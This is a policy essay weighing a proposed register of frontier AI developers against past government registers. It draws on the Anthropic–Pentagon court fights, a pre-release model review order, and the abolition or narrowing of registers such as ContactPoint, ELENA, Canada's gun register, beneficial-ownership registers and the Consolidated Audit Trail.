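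In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or access the model once the military had it. The department had also kept negotiating a contract with the company after calling it a threat. Lin struck down one designation and blocked the wider bans, but left the department free to choose another supplier.

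In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The two laws define the risk differently, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin's case concerned sabotage by an "adversary", while the appeal concerned manipulation by "any person". The majority wrote that the second law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The majority found it reasonable to fear that restrictions built into Claude could make military operations fail.

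The courts also disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon designated Anthropic because it refused a contract term, and that its advocacy played no part. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports.

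Varona (2026) reports in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case and says the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant one.

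#### The export-control order

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an export-control order took Anthropic's frontier models offline for nineteen days in the summer. Customers lost a critical supplier without warning. De Mooy does not report the government's reasons, so readers cannot tell from the article whether the order was an ordinary security measure or a form of pressure.

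#### The voluntary review of new models

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out compulsory licensing.

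The government had a practical reason for wanting early access. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials who learn of such abilities early can help hospitals, banks and utilities fix their systems before attackers get similar tools. Developers also find it harder to prepare for a secret test.

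Critics object to how much discretion the order gives officials. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that classification could let officials widen or narrow the review without telling the public. The order also lets them help choose the trusted partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that this could allow "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

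De Mooy accepts that reviewing such models is reasonable but finds no published criteria for the roughly 100 organisations with early access. The order is also unclear about when the 30 days begin and what happens when they end. De Mooy proposes publishing the threshold but keeping the test methods secret, as export rules have long done for encryption. Companies would also get written reasons and a right to appeal.

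Participation is voluntary, but De Mooy suspects that developers take part because resisting would be worse for them. *New AI Executive Order*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, advises developers to insist on assurances about their information before they give access.

These events are good evidence that the US government will use strong measures against an AI developer, though the parties disagree about whether it was punishing a critic or protecting its military. They are weaker evidence that it would misuse a register. Developers have some reason to worry about misuse, and more reason if the register holds information that officials could use in an unrelated dispute.

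### Would a register give officials much more power?

Governments already have strong powers over AI companies. The Pentagon's use of its control over purchasing threatened Anthropic with far greater losses than New York's fine of $1,000 a day. Officials can also demand documents by subpoena, so a register may add little to what a determined government can find out.

A company can challenge a subpoena in court, as St. Regis did, but it may never learn that one agency has asked another for its file. A register may add little to an open investigation of one company, but it also lets officials quietly search every developer's entry before they have a reason to suspect any of them.

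Supporters of registration can also argue that written duties protect firms from informal pressure. If a law sets fixed fields and deadlines, a developer knows what it must report and when, and a judge can enforce those limits. The tax case supports this, because the courts stopped the IRS by applying two specific conditions in a statute. The protection depends on how the law is drafted, though, and New York's list of fields is open-ended.

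Without any oversight, companies would keep the power that critics do not want officials to have. Hadfield and colleagues consider that undemocratic, and Hegseth made a similar point about the military when he complained about a veto. This is a good argument for some public supervision, but a register of names and contacts would provide part of that supervision while giving officials little to misuse.

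### Which legal limits have held?

| Limit on reuse | What happened | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Taft's promise of 1910 | Officials used census answers to enforce the draft | No |
| Census law of 1929 | The bureau refused antitrust investigators in the 1950s, but Congress had suspended the law from 1942 to 1947 | Yes, except when Congress suspended it |
| Confidentiality promise on oil companies' forms | The Justice Department got access in 1957 | No |
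| 1962 law on companies' copies of census forms | It ended the main struggle over census data about businesses | Apparently |
| Tax confidentiality law | The IRS released 47,289 addresses before a court stopped it | Partly |

Promises not backed by statute failed both times. Statutes protected data better when they named who could receive it and for what purpose. The loosely worded act of 1942 gave the Justice Department a way to get the data. In 1991 the department also decided that the federal energy statistics agency had to give company data to any federal agency that wanted it for official use.

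A 2002 law bars federal agencies from disclosing identifiable data that they collected only for statistics, unless whoever supplied the data consents. Anderson and Seltzer doubted that the law would withstand sustained pressure from a government with an important enough reason. The law probably would not cover an AI register anyway, because officials would use the entries to contact developers and enforce rules.

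New York's law is closer to the permissive act of 1942 than to the tax statute, because the office's discretion to share incident reports and risk summaries would let it send them to a tax or immigration agency. The EU's duty to delete old data is stricter as written, but there has been little time to see whether it works in practice.

Courts may enforce even a precise law too late. The IRS released the addresses in the summer of 2025, and the first order against further sharing came on 21 November. A judge can still forbid ICE to use an address, but cannot make a rival forget Northfield's method for long documents.

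## Why did governments abolish some registers of people?

Some governments decided that limiting the use of a register was not enough and abolished it. Britain, Germany and Canada closed five large registers of people between 2000 and 2012. Ministers cited privacy, cost or doubtful benefit, and in three cases a governing party was keeping an election promise. None of these governments gave a breach of the register as its reason.

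### ContactPoint, England's index of children

Eight-year-old Victoria Climbié died in London in February 2000 after months of abuse by her great-aunt and the woman's partner. Police, hospital staff and social workers from several councils had met her, but they did not combine what they knew. A public inquiry found at least 12 occasions when staff could have prevented her death. The Children Act 2004 then allowed the government to build a single index of every child in England, which it later named ContactPoint.

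The index covered about 11 million children. Each entry gave the child's name, address, sex, date of birth and identifying number, with contact details for the parents or carers, the school, the doctor and other services working with the child. It did not include case notes. A social worker who received a worrying report from a school could look up the child and see who else to call. Mental health, sexual health and drug services were normally listed only with consent, and then only as a "sensitive service".

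The government expected to spend £224 million setting up the index and £41 million a year running it. At least 330,000 people would have access, after training and a criminal records check. They had to give a reason for opening an entry, and the system kept a log.

With so many users, misuse was almost certain. If one user in 10,000 abused the index each year, there would be 33 cases annually, however well engineers protected the central computer. Critics pointed to evidence from the health service in Leeds, where 14,000 staff had logged 70,000 incidents of inappropriate access to records in one month.

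In November 2007 the government announced that the tax authority had lost two disks containing child benefit records on 25 million people. Ministers delayed ContactPoint by five months, although it had nothing to do with the loss, and hired the accountants Deloitte to review its security. Deloitte told the ContactPoint Project Board (2008) that it was generally impressed by the attention to security. It was more worried about the many organisations whose staff would use the index, and warned that "risk can only be managed, not eliminated", as quoted in Digital Health's *Children’s database work resumes after review* (2008). In its response, published in Hansard (2008), the government promised to look at ways to improve controls on the central database and to review its rules for the media used to load it.

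Others objected to the whole idea. *House of Lords on Children's Index* (2007) describes a Lords committee report that was very critical but acknowledged the government's thorough preparations. That July, according to the UK Parliament's *Children Act 2004 Information Database (England) Regulations 2007* (2007), the Lords voted 77 to 38 against a motion regretting that the cost was likely to be out of proportion to the benefit, and 79 to 46 against a second motion on inadequate safeguards. Ian Brown, an Oxford researcher on surveillance, co-wrote a report that judged ContactPoint "almost certainly illegal" under human rights or data protection law.

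The index reached councils across the country in November 2009. Six months later a new coalition took office, and both its parties had promised to close the index. Loughton (2010), the minister responsible, called it "disproportionate and unjustifiable" to hold records on every child and open them to so many people. Officials switched the index off on 6 August 2010. They had two months to destroy the data, though schools, doctors and social services kept their own records (BBC, *Child protection database to be switched off*). A minister later put total spending at about £244 million (Hansard, 2012).

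Family Law's *ContactPoint database to be scrapped* (2010) mentions criticism of security breaches and delays, but Loughton gave neither as a reason for the closure. He objected to how many children the database listed and how many users it had, an objection that would have applied even to a perfectly secure index.

#### What England lost

Baroness Hughes, who had worked on ContactPoint as a minister, defended it in the 2012 debate reported in Hansard. She argued that local arrangements for sharing information had failed for decades and that children had died as a result. She considered the index only a list of professionals that revealed nothing about a child. But it also held home addresses, and a list of the services visiting a family can itself reveal that the family is in trouble. It is harder to answer her practical point that, without such a list, a social worker who receives a report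 about an unfamiliar child doesn't know whom to invite to a meeting.

The coalition considered a smaller national service, limited to vulnerable children. Eileen Munro, who reviewed child protection for the government, found in May 2011 that the arguments were finely balanced and there was no compelling case for it. The government encouraged local teams instead, such as one in Devon that brought several agencies together. The health service later built a system that lets emergency departments check whether a child has a protection plan. It covers far fewer children than ContactPoint did, but it misses children whom no council has yet decided to protect.

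Services still needed a way to match children's records, so in December 2024 another government introduced a bill that allowed for a single identifying number for every child.

### The UK's National Identity Register

The same coalition ended the identity card scheme, which Parliament had approved in 2006. Supporters hoped the cards would reduce identity fraud, illegal working and terrorism. The register behind the cards was to hold fingerprints, photographs, and past and present addresses. The 2006 act also allowed the register to include a record of each time someone checked a person's entry.

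Critics especially disliked the log because it could show when a person had applied for a job or opened a bank account. An AI register could produce a similar log if businesses had to look up a model such as Heron 2 before using it, as McKernon and colleagues propose. The authority's computers could then record which businesses planned to use which model.

Few people ever joined the national identity register, which held the details of 15,000 card holders when ministers destroyed it in February 2011, according to the Home Office's *National identity register destroyed as government consigns ID card scheme to history*. Contractors wiped and shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 back-up tapes within two months of the repeal. In *Cancellation of the ID card scheme*, Green (2011) gave Parliament the contractors' certificates as proof. The destruction cost about £400,000, or £27 for each card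 holder, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ID card database destroyed*.

The Home Office expected to save about £86 million over four years, after paying to end the contracts. It also cancelled £835 million of investment planned up to 2019. Damian Green, the minister in charge, insisted that money was not the reason. The Home Office's *ID cards consigned to history* quotes him calling the ID card scheme "intrusive, bullying, ineffective and expensive", and SecureIDNews' *UK immigration minister destroys remaining identity hard drives* (2011) reports that he thought it wrong in principle.

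Green still supported biometric residence permits for foreign nationals. So ministers who saw a compulsory biometric register of citizens as an attack on liberty kept a similar system for foreign nationals, most of whom could not vote in a general election.

Abolition had little effect on the public because so few people had cards. Card holders lost a travel document, and the government did not refund the £30 that most of them had paid. Citizens continued to prove their identity with passports and driving licences. In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced plans for a new digital identity scheme.

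### ELENA, Germany's store of pay data

Germans who claim unemployment, housing or parental benefit have to prove what they earned, and their employers used to fill in a paper form for each claim. The federal government created ELENA, short for "electronic proof of earnings", to replace these forms. From January 2010 every employer had to send pay data on all its staff, including civil servants, judges and soldiers, to a central store. Benefit offices were to begin retrieving the data in 2012.

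ELENA collected data on everybody because some of them might one day make a claim. By August 2011 the store had received about 700 million records, according to the Bundestag's *Einstellung und Kosten des ELENA-Verfahrens* (2011). It covered more than 35 million employees, so it held about 20 records on each, roughly one for every month it had existed. The first version of the form also covered days on strike, but this question was dropped after trade unions protested.

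The designers encrypted the database and gave its master key to the federal data protection commissioner, who did not run it. A benefit office could open a person's records only if that person consented with a qualified electronic signature, a legally binding signature made with a chip card.

Very few Germans had such a card. The government had assumed that a certificate would cost €10 for three years, but its independent advisers on red tape estimated at least €25, not including the card. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Technologie* (2011), the advisers calculated that ELENA would save businesses about €90 million a year but cost public offices an extra €82 million, mainly because the offices had to reimburse claimants for their signatures. The net gain would have been €8 million a year, or about 23 cents per employee, and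 firms with fewer than ten staff might have lost money.

Associations of local authorities disputed that small gain and calculated extra costs of at least €145 million. Employers said they had already spent several hundred million euros. The government told parliament that it did not know the total, though the law allowed federal spending of up to €11 million a year.

In March 2010 the Federal Constitutional Court set strict conditions for storing telephone and internet records in bulk. The government concluded that it could not lower ELENA's security without breaking them, which ruled out a cheaper way to approve access that might have saved the scheme. The civil liberties group Humanistische Union complained in *Aus für ELENA beschlossen* (2011) that the official reason for ending ELENA had changed from cost to data protection. The two reasons are hard to separate, because the database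 was so large that it needed the safeguard that made the scheme expensive.

The governing parties added the repeal of ELENA to a bill about hotel statistics. The Greens objected to abolishing it so quietly, and the Social Democrats complained that this would send Germany back to the twentieth century. The repeal took effect on 3 December 2011. Three days later the commissioner destroyed the master key, which made the records unreadable, according to the commissioner's report to the Bundestag. The two bodies that held the data then erased it to the standard for state secrets, while the commissioner and the federal cybersecurity office supervised them. Several employers had challenged ELENA in the Constitutional Court, and the commissioner regretted that the court never ruled on it.

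A simpler system called Bea recovered part of the lost benefit. When someone leaves a job, the employer can send proof of earnings straight to the employment agency. Because Bea sends one person's data when it is needed, it doesn't require a store of everyone's pay. The original plan for Bea let employees object to the electronic transfer and gave them a printout so they could correct mistakes. Electronic filing became compulsory for employers in 2023.

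### Canada's Labour Force File

Human Resources Development Canada, the department then responsible for jobs and benefits, kept a research database called the Longitudinal Labour Force File. It combined tax returns with records from many other sources. On 16 May 2000, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Looking back, moving forward* (2000) reported that the database held up to 2,000 facts about each of more than 30 million people.

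The commissioner, Bruce Phillips, admitted that he and his predecessors had assured Canadians that no single federal file on them existed. "We were wrong," Phillips wrote. The objection was that the department had combined facts that Canadians had given to separate offices, each for one purpose, into something close to a profile of every citizen.

The minister, Jane Stewart, announced on 29 May that the department had dismantled the file. She told the Canadian House of Commons (2000) that the commissioner had found no breach of the law and no leak, but that changing technology made her worry about the future. One member had already asked how she would protect Canadians from another "mafia boy" (Canadian House of Commons, 2000). "Mafia boy" was the nickname of a Montreal teenager who had knocked several large websites offline that February.

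Thirteen days is quick for a government, but an opposition member told the Canadian House of Commons that Phillips had been urging Stewart to act for months and that she acted only after the public found out. Tens of thousands of people asked to see their files. If the opposition member was right about the timing, publicity mattered more than the commissioner's private advice.

Most of the facts in the file survived after the department dismantled it. The tax data went back to the revenue agency, as Stewart told the Canadian House of Commons, and other agencies still held their own records. Researchers could still combine data, but only for one approved project at a time. A committee of senior officials reviewed each proposal, the privacy commissioner's office commented on it, and the department's top civil servant decided whether to approve it. By 2001, the commissioner's office had commented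 on more than a dozen proposals. Studies probably took longer to start, but the department kept most of the research benefit without keeping a permanent file.

### Canada's long-gun register

In 1989 a man with a rifle murdered 14 women at an engineering school in Montreal. Canada's Firearms Act of 1995 required every owner of a rifle or shotgun to register it. The register linked about seven million of these guns to their owners by make, model and serial number. Police officers checked it thousands of times a day, before they went to a house or when they traced a weapon.

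The Justice Department had told Parliament that the firearms programme would cost C$119 million and collect C$117 million in fees, leaving taxpayers to pay C$2 million. In December 2002 the auditor general reported that the cost would pass C$1 billion by 2005, with only C$140 million collected in fees. The expected cost to taxpayers had grown more than 400-fold. These figures cover the licensing of owners as well as the register, so calling it a billion-dollar register was somewhat exaggerated.

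Many rural gun owners resented having to register tools that they used for hunting and farming. They also feared that a thief with the list would know which houses to burgle. When the privacy commissioner reviewed the programme in 2001, he found that its security was adequate for the information it held, but he was more troubled by how much it collected. Licence applicants had to disclose a recent divorce, job loss or treatment for depression, and firearms officers could read police information about witnesses and victims.

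The evidence that the gun register helped was disputed. Police chiefs supported it, but criminals rarely register their guns, and an officer who found no entry for a house could not assume it contained no weapon. Gun deaths had been falling before registration began, so it is difficult to say how much difference the register made.

By 2010 the Canadian government had already paid for the expensive computers and the first wave of registrations. The police estimated that ending long-gun registration would save at most about C$4 million a year, so cost was a weak reason to close the register, even though it would have been a good reason not to start it. The House of Commons voted 153 to 151 that September to keep it. The Conservatives, who had long promised to abolish the register, won a majority in 2011 and passed the repeal in April 2012.

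#### The fight over the records

The repeal required officials to destroy the records as soon as feasible. Quebec went to court to get its share for its own register. The police deleted the other provinces' records in late 2012, while the case continued. In March 2015 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the federal government could refuse to hand over Quebec's data.

In a second dispute about the deletion, the federal information commissioner found that the police had destroyed records that a member of the public had already asked to see. Parliament responded in 2015 by changing the law retroactively so that the right of access no longer covered the records.

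Quebec opened its own register in 2018 and had to collect the information again from gun owners. Since 2022, federal law has required gun shops to keep records of rifle and shotgun sales for 20 years, and the police need a judge's permission to see them. Detectives can use these records to trace many newer guns, but an officer on the way to a house cannot use them to look up which guns are inside, as was possible with the old national register.

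### What brought the registers down?

| Register | Main reasons for ending it | Part played by breaches | What took its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContactPoint | Too many children and too many users; an election promise | The loss of the child benefit disks raised fears | Local teams and a smaller health service system |
| National Identity Register | Privacy in principle; an election promise | Feared only | Existing documents for citizens; permits for foreign nationals continued |
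| ELENA | The cost of the security it needed | Feared only | Bea, which moves data only when needed |
| Labour Force File | Privacy in principle, after publicity | Feared only | Separate approval for each research project |
| Long-gun register | Cost overruns, disputed benefit; an election promise | Feared theft, as a lesser complaint | Quebec's register and shops' sales records |

Breaches seem to have had little to do with governments' decisions to abolish registers. The American government kept collecting background checks after its security clearance files were stolen, and companies still file their results through EDGAR, which was also breached. Officials repaired both systems because they could not do without them.

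Most of the abolished registers were easy to give up because they had barely come into use. ContactPoint had been open nationally for only nine months, ELENA had never supplied a record to a benefit office, and only 15,000 people had identity cards. Because these registers ended so early, nobody can know how well they would have worked. It is a mistake to cite them as registers that failed to deliver, although their supporters had not shown that they would deliver either. The long-gun register is the exception, since it was abolished even though police used it every day.

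A change of government mattered most in Britain, where the previous ministers would probably have kept both registers. It mattered less in Germany, where Angela Merkel was chancellor both when ELENA began and when it ended, and it played no part in the abolition of the Labour Force File. Security weaknesses made the privacy objection more convincing and, in ELENA's case, raised costs, but they were never the only reason for abolishing a register.

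These five famous cases are useful mainly because ministers had to explain their reasons in public, but they cannot show how often governments abolish registers. They do show that deletion works best when a law names who must delete the data and who must check that they did. The repeal of ELENA kept the storage bodies in existence until they had finished erasing the data. Congress made no such arrangement for the files on American chemical sites, which were still there when an intruder broke in six months later.

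### Why Germany's register of foreigners survived

Germany's Central Register of Foreign Nationals has drawn fierce criticism for decades. It dates from 1953, and the Nazi government had set up a forerunner in 1938. It has held data on about 26 million people. More than 7,000 authorities and organisations, including the police and customs, can use it, and officials can pass entries to foreign governments. In 2000 privacy campaigners gave the office that ran it a satirical "Big Brother" award for institutional discrimination against people without German citizenship.

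The most serious legal challenge came from Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, who asked officials to delete his entry from a central register. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could keep a central register of other EU citizens only if it held no more data than officials needed to apply the residence rules, and if centralising the data helped them apply those rules more effectively. The court also ruled that Germany could not use these entries to fight crime in general, because it kept no comparable register of its own citizens.

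The ruling restricted the register without closing it. A large part of the immigration system relies on the register, so abolishing it would have disrupted daily decisions on residence and asylum. Closing ELENA caused no such disruption. Usefulness alone does not explain why one register lasted and another did not. The foreign nationals in the German register have little political power, since they cannot vote in federal elections, whereas Canada's gun owners could vote and had a party that took up their cause.

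Germany kept its register, and in 2021 parliament expanded it to include documents such as asylum decisions, over the objections of civil liberties groups. A register becomes harder to remove and easier to expand the longer an authority relies on it. If lawmakers want a real choice about keeping an AI register, they need to review it in its first few years, before other agencies depend on it.

### Do these cases apply to AI companies?

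The comparison is seriously limited because the abolished registers held data on millions of private people, while a register of frontier models would hold data on perhaps twenty large firms. Companies have trade secrets but no childhood or medical records, and most data protection law does not cover them. The argument that ContactPoint was illegal would therefore not work against an entry that gives Heron 2's size and computation, though it would have more force against a list of the engineers who can copy the weights.

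Misuse by ordinary staff would also be much rarer. If 30 officials could open the AI register and one user in 10,000 abused that access each year, there would be about one case every 330 years. The same rate would mean 33 cases a year for ContactPoint. The risk would come more from outside attackers and senior officials, because each entry would be worth far more to most thieves than a child's address.

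ELENA's cost problem is more relevant to an AI register. Security strong enough for the most sensitive fields could cost more than the register is worth, and lawmakers may not be free to choose something cheaper. The Canadian cost overruns are less relevant, since keeping twenty entries is much simpler than registering seven million guns.

The politics would differ too. Few voters will feel that a register of AI developers intrudes on their lives, so pressure to abolish it would come mostly from the firms, which have money and lobbyists. Voters might find a register of AI agents intrusive if its entries could be traced to the people who use them.

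## What happened to registers of companies, trades and dangerous sites?

Registers of company owners, share trades and chemical plants are closer in content to an AI register than the abolished registers of people were. Governments have mostly kept these registers but narrowed them by collecting fewer facts, giving fewer people access or exempting most of the companies that had to file.

### Company owners in the European Union

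Criminals can hide money behind a chain of companies in several countries. EU law therefore makes every member state keep a register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, usually through a stake of at least 25%. (New York asks privately held AI developers to name owners with stakes of at least 5%.) Under a 2015 directive, officials and banks could read the registers, but members of the public had to show a "legitimate interest". A 2018 directive opened the company registers to everyone.

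Transparency International EU's *Public Access to Beneficial Ownership Registers in the European Union* (2026) argues that public access worked. In 2018 the campaign group's Czech branch used Slovakia's register to show that the Czech prime minister was the beneficial owner of a large agricultural company. Luxembourg set up its public register in 2019, and the following year, for the first time, more companies deregistered there than registered. Some owners probably closed their companies to avoid being named, though the figures don't show how many were hiding anything illegal.

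A company owner in Luxembourg went to court, arguing that the register revealed his wealth and address and could lead to his kidnapping. In November 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck down general public access because the interference with privacy was "neither limited to what is strictly necessary nor proportionate" (*Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20*, 2022).

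Transparency International EU calls the fear that ownership registers help kidnappers overstated, because the registers don't show a person's net worth or a company's assets, and owners can usually give a work address. That is fair for a single entry, but a stranger could combine entries to see everything one person owns. The home address is probably the most dangerous detail in an entry, and a state can hide it without hiding the owner. France did this for company directors in 2025, after criminals kidnapped several cryptocurrency entrepreneurs.

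The court had accepted that journalists and campaigners have a legitimate interest in the data. Even so, at least eight countries suspended public access straight after the ruling and shut out journalists too.

#### The new rules on access

Under a 2024 European Union directive, *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest*, journalists, civil society groups and academics may read the registers if their work is connected with fighting money laundering. People who are likely to do business with a company and want to avoid a link to money laundering also qualify. Officials decide other requests case by case.

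These readers see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality, country of residence and share of the company. In Belgium, companies also file with the register each owner's full home address, national identity number and documents that prove the stake. Outside readers never see those documents, according to the law firm ALTIUS's *Can Anyone Access The UBO Register?* (2026).

The registers must also log who reads them, and an owner can ask who has looked. If the reader was a journalist or a campaigner, the owner learns only that person's occupation. This protects the reader's identity but still warns the owner, who may then move the money.

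Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the access rules into law. In September the Commission sent formal letters to 18 that had not reported doing so. Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, found that only Austria had put new rules into operation by 25 November, and found no new steps in eleven of the countries. Some of them, including France and Luxembourg, already offered a form of access.

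Earlier tests of legitimate interest worked badly. Open Ownership's *Striking a balance* reports that under the 2015 directive many investigative journalists either could not get the data or could not use it effectively. Until this year, an applicant in Ireland generally had to connect the company with a convicted money launderer or with assets in a high-risk country, according to Mondaq's *AMLD6 And Beneficial Ownership Central Registers*. Journalists therefore needed to know much of what they were trying to find out before they could see the data.

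The Court of Justice of the European Union has since gone further. Latvia let anyone download the names, identity numbers and contact addresses of all shareholders in public limited companies, and 17 minority shareholders objected. In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026), the court found that publishing small shareholders' details did nothing useful for people dealing with the company. It also objected that unidentified users could download the data in bulk and that nobody could control the copies afterwards.

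### The American register of owners

The United States created a register of company owners under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021. From January 2024, companies had to give the Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, each owner's name, date of birth and address, with the number and a picture of a passport or driving licence. FinCEN expected about 32 million companies to file. The entries were for law enforcement and, with a customer's consent, banks, and the public could never read them.

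Supporters wanted to use the data to expose the misuse of shell companies, which exist mainly on paper. Small businesses complained about the paperwork and questioned whether Congress had the power to demand it. A federal judge in Alabama ruled the act unconstitutional in March 2024, but an appeals court reversed that decision in December 2025.

By then the government had dropped most of the scheme anyway. An interim rule exempted all domestic companies in March 2025, and a final rule made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still file, but only about foreign individuals. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), the U.S. Department of the Treasury also promises to delete what Americans have already filed. According to Aschettino's *FinCEN Permanently Frees U.S. Companies and Persons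 From CTA Beneficial Ownership Reporting*, FinCEN will do this once, in coordination with the National Archives.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that exempting American companies cut red tape without compromising national security. That is hard to reconcile with the register's purpose. A money launderer can now set up an anonymous company in an American state and file nothing with FinCEN, so the register misses much of what it was meant to catch. An American AI register with the same exemption would leave out most of the leading developers.

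The law firm Butler Snow warns in *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* that the exemption for domestic companies may not be permanent. The act is still in force, so a later government could write a new rule requiring them to report. After the deletion, it would have to collect the data again, as Quebec did for its gun register.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

In May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and regulators took almost five months to explain why. Their records were spread across many separate systems. In 2012 the SEC, the stock market regulator, ordered the exchanges to build a single database, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). Exchanges and brokers must report every order for a share or a listed option, and each time someone routes, changes, cancels or executes it. Only regulators can search the records.

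The original plan also required customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, called the database "a ripe target for cyber criminals" in a statement carried by Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information From CAT*. The 2016 theft from the SEC's filing system made that warning plausible.

The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) describes how the agency cut the personal data in stages. In 2020 it let brokers leave out social security numbers, account numbers and full dates of birth. In February 2025 it dropped names, addresses and birth years for most Americans. In January 2026 it extended this to foreigners and companies, and approved deleting the customer details already in the database.

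#### Following a customer without a name

Regulators can still follow one customer across several brokers. Each broker converts the customer's social security number into another value and sends that value to a separate part of the system. The system converts it again, into a code the broker never sees. The same person gets the same code at every broker, so an investigator can find all of that person's trades without knowing who the person is. If the trades look suspicious, the investigator asks one of the brokers for the name.

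Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, opposed the 2025 decision to stop collecting names and addresses for the Consolidated Audit Trail. "We are wiping away the fingerprints from the scene of the crime," she said, as quoted in CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). She thought regulators would find it harder to understand suspicious trading or prevent a market disruption. The SEC can still request the names from brokers, so it has lost speed more than information, though delay matters most in a crisis. The SEC judged the delay worth accepting because attackers had become more sophisticated.

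#### Cost and control

Cost caused at least as much trouble as privacy. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the agency estimated in 2016 that CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, more than four times as much. The designers had planned for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Removing personal data was expected to save only about $12 million.

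In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It found that the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass all their CAT costs on to brokers, and had relied on its out-of-date 2016 analysis. Investors have also sued over whether the SEC had the authority to create CAT. In March 2026 the SEC approved further savings, including deleting data more than three years old, as Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026) reports. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

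In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to replace the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). On 20 November it proposed to keep the database, run it directly and pay for it with money from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that brokers would send substantially the same data as now, and that only authorised regulatory staff could use it, and only for regulatory purposes. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. If the change goes ahead, the SEC will pay for the data it wants, so it will have more reason to limit costs. It will also control the database, and the exchanges, which now share control, will have less power to object if the SEC asks for more data.

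### Worst-case chemical accidents

In the 1990s American chemical plants had to work out what would happen if their largest tank failed. For a toxic gas, the owner assumed that all of it escaped within ten minutes in still weather, then estimated how far a dangerous cloud would spread and how many people lived within that distance. About 15,000 sites had to send these scenarios to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) by June 1999, along with their accident records and safety plans.

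The EPA had intended to put the scenarios online. Neighbours had a strong claim to them, because a family can't decide whether to live near a plant, or press it to use a safer chemical, without knowing the danger. Campaigners also hoped that publicity would shame companies into keeping smaller stocks. But the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the chemical industry pointed out that a terrorist could find the best targets by sorting a national database by the number of people at risk.

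The EPA agreed in 1998 to keep the scenarios off its website, but anyone could still use the Freedom of Information Act to request the whole database and publish it elsewhere. Congress closed this route in August 1999 with the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act. The act also made most plants hold a public meeting about their risks.

Under rules issued in 2000, people can read the scenarios on paper in about 50 government reading rooms. They must show identification, and they can take notes but not copies. Each visitor can see ten sites a month from anywhere in the country, plus all the sites in the area where they live or work. Someone who lives near a plant can therefore learn the same facts about it as before, but must travel to a reading room. At ten sites a month, someone who wants to compare every plant in the country would need 1,500 months.

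Critics replied that keeping the information secret did not remove the tanks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a sewage works in Washington replaced chlorine gas with a safer liquid, which protected its neighbours better than hiding the figures could. The EPA took the less sensitive parts of the plans offline after the same attacks. It put basic facts about the sites on a public website in 2024 and removed them in April 2025. The restrictions on the scenarios remain. The scenarios are separate from the security plans in the chemical-site system that an intruder entered in 2024.

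### REACH, a register that holds trade secrets

The EU's chemicals law, REACH, has separated public information from business secrets since 2007. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency in Helsinki. It cannot legally sell the substance in the EU without registering. The company reports what the substance is, how much it handles, how people use it and what tests have found.

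Suppose a company makes 640 tonnes of a solvent each year. The agency publishes the solvent's hazards, the main test results and advice on safe use, and the company cannot keep these secret. The agency normally also publishes the company's name and a tonnage range, such as 100 to 1,000 tonnes. The company can ask it to withhold either one, but must pay a fee and explain how publication would hurt its business. The agency normally keeps the exact tonnage, the names of customers and the full recipe of any mixture secret, but it can release them in an emergency that threatens health or the environment.

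Environmental groups wanted more openness, and in 2012 the agency began publishing the names of companies that had not justified secrecy. REACH has become more open about company names, unlike the American registers, but it has been less successful at getting good data. Many companies filed incomplete safety information, and in 2020 the EU required the agency to check 20% of files, up from 5%.

The division suits an AI register's commercial fields. Northfield could publish that Heron 2 used between 10^26 and 10^27 operations and give the exact figure only to the regulator. The division suits hazardous findings much less well. Workers who learn from a test that a solvent damages the lungs know to wear masks, but a published method of getting past Heron 2's block on virus questions would mainly help people who want to misuse the model.

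### Which cuts did the least damage?

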